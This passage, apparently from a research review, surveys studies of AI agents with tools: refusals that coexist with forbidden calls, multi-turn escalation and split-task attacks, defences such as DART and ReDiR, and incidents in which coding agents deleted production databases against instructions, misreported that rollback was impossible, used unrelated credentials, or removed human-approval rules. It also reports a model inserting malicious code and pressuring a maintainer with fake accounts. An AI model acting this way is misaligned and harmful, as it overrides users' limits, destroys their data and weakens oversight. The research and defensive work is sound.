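When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 sessions but made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. When the system prompt told the models to check for authorisation first, the rates fell to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. The models still refused and made a forbidden call in 219 sessions, about 5% of all sessions with this prompt.

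More often, the models that made forbidden calls did not refuse. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 69% of sessions. It also refused in 21% of sessions and passed personal data on to the user in 46%.

Only the final reply counts as the refusal, and it comes after all the tool calls. A model might look up a record that turns out to be confidential and then decline to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a failure because in a real system the query would already have reached the database. That is reasonable, but this kind of refusal is more like the delayed refusals in the padding experiment than like a model saying one thing while doing another.

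In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a harmful request, the address of a relevant web page and a tool for opening it. When a model opened the page, it also refused in words in the same turn 33.6% of the time, which makes it less likely that the refusals were reactions to the tool's output. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. However, opening a page does no direct damage, and a model could sensibly read one before deciding whether to help.

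A model that rarely uses its tools can also look safer than it is. Mistral-7B opened the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from its own knowledge. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test with the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of sessions, which explains most of its lead over the other models. Among sessions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

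### What a visible tool changes

Yu and colleagues compared text-only sessions with sessions in which the model could see a tool and use it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* breaks this change into steps. Researchers at KU Leuven gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm under five conditions. These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Condition | Average of eight models | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
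|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | 92 | 94 | 100 |
| Chat with a system prompt written for an agent | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| Tools visible, but the model must answer in prose | 77 | 55 | 89 |
| The same, with a system prompt that also asks for tool calls | 69 | 40 | 83 |
| Tools visible, and the model must carry out the request | 53 | 10 | 79 |

Adding an agent's system prompt did not by itself consistently change how often models refused. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the instructions asked for an answer in prose, and fell again when the instructions asked for action. Models that refused at almost the same rate in chat refused at very different rates when asked to act with tools.

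The scoring also changed, from a language model judging replies in the two conditions without tools to a program looking for harmful tool calls in the other three. This change coincides with the first large drop, so it could account for some of the drop.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity only if they have its weights, so the internal evidence comes from open-weight models and not from Claude or GPT-5.2. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The KU Leuven team recorded these just before the model began its reply and compared the averages for harmful and harmless requests:

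harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

A new request's "harm reading" is higher the further its activations lie in this direction. The team worked out the direction from chats and then applied it to requests with tools. When one harmful and one harmless request are picked at random, the harmful one has the higher reading 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activations therefore still reflected much of the harm when the models had tools.

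With tools, though, the models tended to refuse harmful requests only when the reading was above a certain level, while in chat most of them refused almost regardless of the reading. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools.

This difference in thresholds describes how readings and refusals correlate in each setting, but doesn't show why. Direct tests on seven of the models gave causal evidence for a narrower claim, that the models represent harm with partly different neurons in chat and in tool use. The researchers cannot tell which stage of training created the difference. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning where possible.

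In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct causal test on five open-weight models. When given tools, the models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. An internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five.

The researchers then raised the refusal signal to its level in chat, which should have eliminated the unsafe calls if the weaker signal were their only cause. In four models, only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls disappeared, mostly because the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. In Gemma 3 27B, 90% disappeared, but it had made few unsafe calls to begin with. The weaker signal is therefore part of the cause, and the smaller part in most of these models, unless one signal at one point in the model is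 too crude a measure of refusal.

Nawal and colleagues adjusted the internal activity associated with written refusals in seven models and checked whether the models' tool calls changed. They changed in four models, but the effect ranged from 71 percentage points fewer harmful calls to 12 points more. The test was inconclusive in the other three. Written refusals and tool calls seem to share some internal mechanisms, and how much they share depends on the model.

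### Whether training shaped words but not actions

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models generate text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the text. For example, in some of their sessions GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the same data in full in its tool calls. The explanation also fits the chat-based safety training of the Claude 4 models.

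Yet training a model only on words can change how it uses tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which included a tool call. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made about 95% or more of the harmless calls. The other four runs were inconclusive because the models also became worse at using the tool for harmless requests, or stopped using it. These are single runs on small models, but the three successes are hard to explain if words and actions are entirely separate.

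Anthropic found something similar in a larger model. Its researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Misaligned actions in fictional agent scenarios fell from 22% to nearly zero, although the chats contained no tool use. In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training. The model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Safety training on text therefore carries over to actions, but unevenly, and a model may need more varied examples before it carries over reliably.

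Task framing is a rival explanation, since a prompt written for an agent might push a model towards finishing the job. The KU Leuven results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because such a prompt had little effect until the tools were visible. But wording clearly matters once the model can see the tools. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of sessions when the system prompt encouraged tool use and in 73% when it urged caution. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of their requests along with the tools, so they can't tell how much of their gap comes from each.

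Another possibility is that the models did not take the simulated tools seriously. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools return confidential data without requiring a login, which a real system should not do. In one infrastructure session, Claude recognised a jailbreak attempt and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four live credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. The controls blocked those requests, but the same calls would have succeeded in the sessions without controls.

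A model's stated belief that a situation isn't real may not be what drives its harmful actions. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

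Unclear rules probably explain part of the results from the simulated bank. Violations were most common when the request called the transfer an internal adjustment or required arithmetic, so a model could have treated the transfer as exempt from the limit, or miscalculated. Neither mistake explains why Llama broke the limit on 63% of plain requests. Cartagena and Teixeira's definition of a forbidden call is also strict. Their program flagged 3.8% of sessions with legitimate requests, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one of these, DeepSeek only had to check a logging setting, but after finding it, fetched the entire configuration, which the program counted as exposing secrets. AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious, which leaves much less room for misunderstanding, and refusals of those fell too.

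### From these agents to coding agents

The infrastructure tasks in *Mind the GAP* are the closest to a coding agent's work, since they involve settings files and credentials. They were also among the hardest. With the neutral prompt, the six models on average avoided forbidden calls in 21% of infrastructure sessions, compared with 56% in human resources. Claude managed 49% and DeepSeek 5%. But these tasks test whether an agent will read things it shouldn't, not whether it will write malicious code.

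Most of the agents in these papers had a few specialised tools, such as one for making a transfer or retrieving a patient's record. Seeing such a tool tells the model that the harmful action is available, which may be why visibility alone lowered refusals. A coding agent does most of its work with general tools that edit files and run commands. These tools have harmless names, and any harm comes from what the model writes into the call. Nobody has repeated the KU Leuven experiment with general tools, so the effect could be much larger or smaller there.

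The line between words and actions is also less clear in programming. If a user asks for malware, the program is the same text whether the model prints it in a chat or saves it to a file. Safety training on chats therefore covers some of what a coding agent writes, but less of what it runs. Even so, most models in JAWS-Bench were less safe as agents than in chat.

Model size and session length also limit the comparison. The models that researchers could inspect have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and most are much smaller than the models behind commercial coding agents. Researchers examined these models' activations as they decided whether to make a single tool call. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls, and by the time it reaches a harmful step, its context contains a long record of its earlier actions.

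## Harm built up over several turns

Most of the tool experiments so far involved a single forbidden call. A user can also spread a harmful task over a conversation, so that no message or tool call looks harmful by itself.

### Why every step can pass a check

Suppose a company keeps two copies of a record and needs at least one of them. A user asks an agent to delete the first copy, and a few turns later asks it to delete the second. Each request looks routine, because deleting a duplicate does no harm while the other copy exists. The two deletions are harmful only together, so even an accurate check can't detect the harm by examining one request at a time. Making the check stricter would only block the deletion of duplicates in general, including harmless deletions.

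In this example, also checking the folder would be enough to show that the second deletion removes the last copy. But sometimes the evidence is in the conversation rather than the files, such as when a user explains what a file controls and later asks for a small change to it. The check then needs to include the earlier messages too.

The agent's model has those messages in its context but can still fail to judge them as a whole, just as it can when a harmful goal is spread across one long input. A conversation adds another problem, because the agent has already acted on the earlier messages by the time the last one arrives.

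### Boiling the Frog

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on requests that escalate gradually. Each test is a scripted conversation, usually of 4 to 20 turns, between an office worker and an agent that can list, read and write files. The files persist between turns. Early turns ask for harmless work, later ones may mention a deadline or a manager's wishes, and at a chosen point the user makes a risky request.

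In one conversation, the file contains a company's rules for releasing AI models. The user has the agent explain the rules, raise a testing threshold and look for what is slowing down a release. The risky request is to change or remove the requirement for human approval. The researchers withhold the request's wording.

The researchers score each attack by comparing the file before and after the risky turn, using fixed rules and a language model as judge. They count an attack as successful only if the file has reached an unsafe state that they defined in advance, such as a release that no longer needs approval, so an agent that refuses in words but makes the unsafe edit anyway fails the test. If the file changed but the result is unclear, they count the attack as unsuccessful.

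By this measure, 623 of 1,403 risky requests succeeded, or 44.4%. (The paper's policy section gives 42.6%, which doesn't match these counts.) Here are the results by model, in per cent:

| Model | Risky request succeeded | Result unclear | Harmless edits made | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93 | 6 | 88 | 0 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87 | 10 | 94 | 6 |
| Devstral 2512 | 51 | 42 | 61 | 11 |
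| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 19 | 81 | 40 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 38 | 24 | 65 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25 | 22 | 67 | 41 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 92 | 69 |
| GLM 5.1 | 21 | 26 | 84 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 22 | 65 | 45 |

Gemini's rate of 92.9% is more than four times Claude Haiku's 20.5%, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. If all the unclear results were unsafe, the overall rate would be 64%, and Devstral's rate would be about as high as Gemini's.

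The last column corrects for agents that look safe because they do little. The score is

s × (e − u),

where s is the share of harmless tasks the agent completes correctly, e is the share of harmless requests that lead it to change a file, and u is the share of risky requests that lead to an unsafe change. If u is larger than e, the score is zero. Claude Haiku has the lowest attack success rate, but GPT-5.3 Codex scores higher because it makes far more of the harmless edits.

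The correction matters most when the scaffold changes. Running GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the model made only 6.4% of the harmless edits there, and its Safe Agency Score fell to 0.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5's results changed little in Claude Code, where 24.4% of attacks succeeded.

Conversations about weakening human control over AI systems, like the one about release rules, had an average success rate of 93.3%, and no model was below 70%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that these edits look like ordinary administration, and acknowledge that the scenario design may explain part of the high rate. An agent also cannot know whether the office worker is entitled to change the rule, so some of the responses counted as failures could be cases where the agent obeyed someone with the authority to ask.

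Risky requests succeeded most often between turns 3 and 10, and those in the first turn succeeded less often than most later ones. The pattern varied by model. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 72% of the slowest-building conversations but rarely did so when the request came early, while Devstral complied with every early request.

Because the conversations follow a script, a later request doesn't give the user extra attempts. However, the requests at different positions come from different conversations, so later requests may also differ in content, and the turns before them often add pressure. Placing the same request at different points in the same conversation would be a cleaner test of position. The researchers also ran each conversation only once per model.

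### More turns or more attempts?

In other experiments, the attacker adapts to the agent's replies. For *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 cases from sequences of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless. They wrote the earlier turns into the session history as if the agent had cooperated, so the model under test only had to make the last call. An attacking model had up to three turns to get it to do so and could change its approach after each reply. The results therefore show how an agent continues such a session, but not whether it would have started one.

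Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the attack succeeded in an average of 80.0% of cases within one attempt, 88.9% within two and 91.2% within three. These rates are close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the tools and data in advance. When the tools were live and the attacker could not see the data, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5% on a set of 32 tasks.

Li and colleagues removed the earlier turns from 390 cases to measure the effect of the history. The attack success rate fell from 95.1% to 72.8%. They attribute the difference to the history, but the full version allowed three attempts and the shortened version only one. In the main test, the second and third attempts added 6 to 11 percentage points for seven of the eight models, so extra attempts could explain roughly a quarter to a half of the 22-point gap. Most of these attacks also didn't need a gradual build-up,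 since the last step usually succeeded without any history.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) plots attack success against the number of turns the attacker could use. The curves cover two of the benchmark's five attack types and two models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, both now old. For one of these types, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from zero with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, it levelled off at about 90% by the third turn.

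These curves could mean that an agent's safety wears down during a session. But the attacker adapts after each turn, so every extra turn is also an extra attempt. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.275 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.725⁵ ≈ 0.80. An agent whose safety never weakened could therefore reach the same 80%.

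Jiang and colleagues also let the attacker refine its text more times, but this raised success less than extra turns did. This is some evidence that extra turns help the attacker for reasons beyond the added effort, though refining a message may help less than another try at the agent. A direct test would give a single-message attacker as many fresh sessions as the gradual attacker has turns.

The newer models in *AgentLAB* resisted persuasion better than split tasks. Persuasion over several turns succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 27.2% of cases, while splitting the task into harmless-looking tool calls succeeded in 73.3%. For GPT-5.1, the rates were 59.8% and 94.6%. Here too, the number of attempts may explain part of the difference, because the attacker had up to 20 turns for split tasks and only 7 for persuasion.

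The largest contrast is in the study of GitHub Copilot. Four models produced harmful completions in all 816 attempts in a multi-turn coding workflow, compared with 8 of 816 under each of three baselines.

### Hostile text that stays in the session

An attacker's text stays in the history, so it could affect the agent's later work, including tasks unrelated to the attack. No experiment here tests such tasks directly. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests whether a safety reminder still works when a jailbreak attempt is in the context.

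The researchers built 192 workplace tasks in which the user also asks for something the rules prohibit. They paused eight open-weight models before the decisive action and continued each session twice, once after a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once after a reminder to check for harm and missing permissions.

Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action after both reminders in 85.7% of these pairs, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder also interfered with harmless versions of the tasks. In 13.1% of those pairs, Mistral-Small-24B finished the work after the neutral reminder but not after the safety reminder.

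The researchers ran every session both with the hostile text and with neutral text in its place, and the effect varied between models. With the hostile text, unauthorised actions that persisted despite the safety reminder were more common in two models, less common in five and equally common in one. They rose from 7 to 50 of 380 pairs for Mistral-Small-24B but fell from 341 to 310 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B's main problem is therefore that it carries out prohibited requests whether or not its context contains a jailbreak attempt.

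### Defences that follow the whole session

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. This cut the attack's success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third attempt. With ToolShield, which adds safety guidelines learned from earlier attacks, the rate after three attempts was lower, at 78.1%.

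The attacker's success rate fell by 7 to 10 points when it had the exact text of the installed defence. It started making arguments to get around that instruction, and these gave the agent new reasons for suspicion.

Checking messages one at a time also helps. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard, a classifier that labels each user message, cut the success rate of split-task attacks against GPT-5.1 from 94.6% to 48.6%. Many of those attacks must have included a message that looked suspicious on its own.

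Other defences track the session inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, present DART, which measures how far the session has moved the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful behaviour. Let h₀ be the activations after the system prompt alone, hₜ the activations after t further pieces of context, and u the harmful direction. Each piece adds (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) · u to a running total. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is

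Aₜ = (hₜ − h₀) · u,

the net movement since the start. Several small movements can therefore set off an alarm that none of them would set off alone. When the total passes a threshold, DART finds the piece that contributed most and adds a reminder telling the agent not to carry out that step or the wider task.

Ordinary work also moves the activations, and this drift can hide an attack. The researchers therefore removed the directions in which harmless sessions typically move. On ASEval, a benchmark where only about a quarter of the context pieces are hostile, this raised the share of attacks DART caught from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%. On MT-AgentRisk, which spreads each harmful task over several turns, DART caught every attack. AgentSpec, a defence that checks each tool call against written rules, flagged none of those attacks.

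*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReDiR, which acts before the model chooses an action. A small trained add-on condenses the whole session into eight vectors, which ReDiR adds to the model's input. The researchers first gave a model each harmful task in one plain statement and kept its safe responses. They then trained the add-on so that the model would respond the same way when the task was spread over several turns. The method uses the gap between stated and inferred goals by treating a model's refusal of the plainly stated task as the correct response when the same task is spread out.

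The table compares the results. Dai and colleagues also tested MAGE, in which a second model keeps a safety record of the session and judges each action.

| Defence and test | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | False alarms or refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART, MT-AgentRisk, six models | 84% | 25% | 12% of harmless sessions | 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step |
| DART, ASEval, six models | 97% | 52% | None | 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step |
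| ReDiR, MT-AgentRisk, three models | 48–66% | 0–8% | 0 of 50 harmless tasks | 0.6 to 4.9 seconds per action |
| MAGE, MT-AgentRisk, three models | 48–66% | 20–34% | 5 of 50 harmless tasks | A second model using about 8 GB of memory |
| ToolShield, MT-AgentRisk, three models | 48–66% | 32–55% | 0 of 50 harmless tasks | A longer prompt, and test runs for each new tool |

The DART and ReDiR rows aren't directly comparable because the models and the scoring differ. DART counts an attack as successful if the agent's final reply doesn't refuse. An agent can refuse in words after it has already made a harmful call, so DART's 25% may be too low. ReDiR counts whether the agent completed the harmful task, which is a better measure.

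DART's results also show that detection alone does not stop every attack. DART detected every attack in MT-AgentRisk, but a quarter still succeeded because some models went ahead despite the reminder. Qwen3-14B, which often ignored the reminder in the lingering-context experiment, complied with half of the MT-AgentRisk attacks.

ReDiR has the strongest results, but it learned from 55 tasks in the same benchmark used to test it. It also worked on eight sets of tools that were not in its training, where at most 6.8% of attacks succeeded, and it remained effective when the researchers put up to eight harmless requests before the final one to dilute the evidence. It helped much less on AgentDojo, which tests instructions hidden in tool output, where it cut attack success for one model from 20.7% to 13.1%. ReDiR caused no false refusals on 50 harmless tasks, but a sample that small is compatible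 with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a commercial service can't add them itself. The researchers tested them on open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, not on the larger models behind commercial coding agents.

For the office files in their benchmark, Bisconti and colleagues recommend more conventional protections, such as filters on what the agent can write and human approval for changes to files that contain safety rules. These controls work the same way at turn 20 as at turn 1, but someone has to decide in advance which files need them.

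## Unauthorised actions on ordinary tasks

An agent can cause serious damage by doing more than the user authorised, even when nobody has asked for anything harmful or tried to manipulate it. Coding agents deleted two companies' databases this way, one in 2025 and one in 2026, and researchers have since measured how often agents overstep on routine work.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The project was also under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the software. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live data.

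The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback "did work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Fortune (2025) lists the company's fixes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code.

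The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging (test) environment. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

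The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single request. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

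Crane wrote this account about 30 hours after the deletion, when the loss still looked permanent. Railway later recovered the database with all its data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Railway published. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

### The model's error and the excess permissions

Both agents made errors that their permissions don't excuse. Replit's agent broke a direct instruction. Cursor's agent used a credential meant for another purpose to delete a volume nobody had asked it to delete. The agent later wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging.

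The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands (git tracks changes to code) unless the user asks for them. The rule was probably still in its context, unlike a rule lost when the context is summarised. But the rule mentions only git, so the agent had to work out that it should be at least as careful with a database. The agent wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, when asked to account for the deletion, and it may not describe how the agent made the decision.

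These errors became emergencies because of the permissions the agents had. Replit's development agent could reach production data. At PocketOS, the same request would have failed if the token had been limited to the staging environment. A delay would also have helped. Railway held deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to those requests too.

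Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that tokens limited to a single project or environment existed, but admits that the set-up process didn't make this option obvious. Crane is still partly right, because Abdelwahab describes no token that would have allowed changes to domains but not deletions.

### Benign tasks with something to damage

Incidents like these become news because they are dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often agents overstep. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this with 500 harmless tasks. In one, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but is the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Sonnet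 4.6 deleted all five.

The researchers call an action overeager if

the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, **and** it changes something or reads sensitive data.

An agent therefore passes if it considers deleting the credentials but doesn't do it, or if it reads an ordinary project file it didn't need.

To build the tasks, the researchers started from examples written by experts and varied the wording, the files, the distractions, the traps and how clearly the request stated its limits. A trap is a specific out-of-scope action, such as deleting the credentials file. They then ran each task with three scripted behaviours, from cautious to overeager, and recorded the set of traps that each one triggered. They kept a task only if

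T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager).

The symbol ⊆ means that every trap in the first set is also in the second. This condition removes tasks in which caution makes no difference. It also had to be possible to finish every task without triggering a trap.

Qu and colleagues logged the agents' commands and file edits and compared the files before and after each run. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent triggered at least one trap, for the three models they tested in all four scaffolds. The last column shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

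| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 71.6 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 74.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Of the three models, it took them most often in Claude Code and least often in Codex, so models and scaffolds can only be ranked in combination. OpenHands completed the most tasks, so its low rates don't come from doing less.

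The researchers credit OpenHands' design, which has the agent ask before it continues. That is plausible, but the scaffolds also have different tools and system prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The researchers turned off the permission checks, so the rates measure what the agents attempt without them, not what would happen to a user who reviews each command.

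The true rates are probably somewhat lower. A person reviewed a sample of 50 runs and found that the automatic rules had caught every overeager run, but that only 76% of the runs they flagged were actually overeager. All the false alarms came from one kind of trap, which was also among those triggered most often.

### Telling the agent its limits

Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. Qu and colleagues tested whether such a list would help by writing 76 tasks in two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

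The effect of clearer limits nearly vanished in the main benchmark, where the wording, files and traps also varied. The difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. The larger effect came from 76 tasks that the researchers had picked by hand, and they regard it as an upper bound. Results on this smaller set were also unstable. With a different random seed, MiniMax's rate without stated limits was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

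Stated limits probably help most when they name what the agent would otherwise damage. Lemkin's instruction did cover what the agent went on to do, but the agent disobeyed it.

General advice seems to help even less. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested prompt rules telling agents to inspect the relevant files and stay within the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate across 11 kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% in the open-source scaffold smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Combining rules with narrower tools suited to each task cut the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%.

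### Unrequested changes that task scores miss

*SWE-Misbehavior* covers smaller oversteps than deleting a database. Its roughly 7,400 test cases come from 115 real code repositories and involve simple tasks, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. In each case, Do and colleagues checked for changes that the task didn't require.

The table gives results, in per cent, for tasks in which the agent only had to run or test an existing function. "Environment changed" covers actions such as installing packages that the task didn't need.

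| Scaffold and model | Left unrequested files | Edited unrelated files | Environment changed | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9 | 28 | 1 |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 41 | 11 | 3 | 12 |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 11 | 11 | 46 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 21 | 13 | 17 | 32 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 30 | 53 | 50 |

Claude Code failed only about one task in 200, but it changed the environment in more than a quarter of the tasks and usually left extra files behind. Ordinary coding benchmarks miss this because they check whether the finished code works, and an unneeded package or stray script seldom breaks a test. The credentials example is a more serious case of the same problem, because an agent that deletes all five files would still pass a test that checks only whether the rubbish is gone.

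Many of these changes are harmless, however. The extra files include test scripts, which an agent may reasonably write when asked to test a function. The paper also reports that GPT-5 in smolagents altered the user's input in 50.5% of cases, but in those code-writing tasks the researchers compared only the docstring, the written description inside a function. Rewording a docstring without permission is annoying, but it doesn't change what the program does.

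Unauthorised changes during file management are more worrying. GPT-5 in smolagents deleted files it had not been told to delete in 24% of file-management tasks, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 12%.

A language model judged whether the environment had changed and whether the agent had completed the task. It agreed with human reviewers 92.5% of the time on environment changes but only 72% on task completion, so the last column is the least reliable.

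OpenHands had the lowest rates in Qu and colleagues' benchmark, yet with Gemini it changed the environment in more than half of these tasks. The two studies use different models and different thresholds. This one counts an unnecessary package, while Qu and colleagues count only the traps they set. An agent could therefore be good at avoiding serious damage and still make unnecessary changes.

### Do agents overstep more as a session goes on?

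Most of these tasks are short. In a long session, an agent might gradually stop following a rule even though the rule is still in its context.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this with three pairs of competing values: usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. The system prompt contained a rule favouring one side of a pair. For example, one rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, and the opposite rule required anonymisation. The agent then received 12 coding requests in random order. In half of the experiments, the researchers added a new code comment arguing against the rule before each request. They ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

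Without pressure from the comments, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule against anonymising data, but it almost always did when the comments argued for privacy. Haiku also broke this rule much more often under pressure. Both models almost always followed the opposite rule, which required anonymisation. Comments about the usefulness of data, however, led Grok to export personal records that it had been told to anonymise.

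GPT-5 mini and Haiku thus broke rules mostly in favour of greater safety. A company might welcome an agent that declines to put passwords in its code, but the agent is still overriding its instructions because of a comment, and anyone who can edit the code could exploit that.

The effect of the number of steps was much less consistent. Under pressure to favour security over efficiency, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to violations in every run by the ninth step, while Haiku and Grok rarely broke the rule at any point. Each step added another comment, so GPT-5 mini's rise could be due to the growing number of arguments in its context rather than the length of the session. The runs without pressure are a better test of length, and most of them had few violations throughout. Violations of the convenience rule did increase for GPT-5 mini and Grok, but a second check found no sign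 that they were deliberate, so the models may have failed to apply the rule.

### Prohibitions, requirements and manner

Three of the eight formatting rules in Gamage's debugging sessions required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and the other five prohibited something. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions at turn 5, a third at turn 16 and a fifth at turn 25.

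A required item appears in each reply, so the model can copy it from its earlier output. If the rule instead forbids bullet points, following it leaves nothing to copy, and once the model has used one, the history contains an example of breaking the rule. Gamage thinks the main cause is that the growing context draws attention away from the rule, but acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out copying as the reason the model keeps following requirements.

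If bans on risky actions behave the same way, a company could see its agent adding the right labels to every reply and wrongly assume it was following the other rules. But the evidence that prohibitions and requirements differ in general is weak. Most of the decline came from the bullet-point rule. Mistral also started to ignore a ban on code blocks, but compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed above 85% in all four models with detailed results. Compliance with some requirements was poor from the start. For example, Qwen 3.5 often left out a closing tag required in every reply. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

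A change in how an agent talks is also weak evidence about how safely it acts. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex. They copied the history at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it might name Python. With the history of one long session in context, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points further from their usual assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did with filler of the same length.

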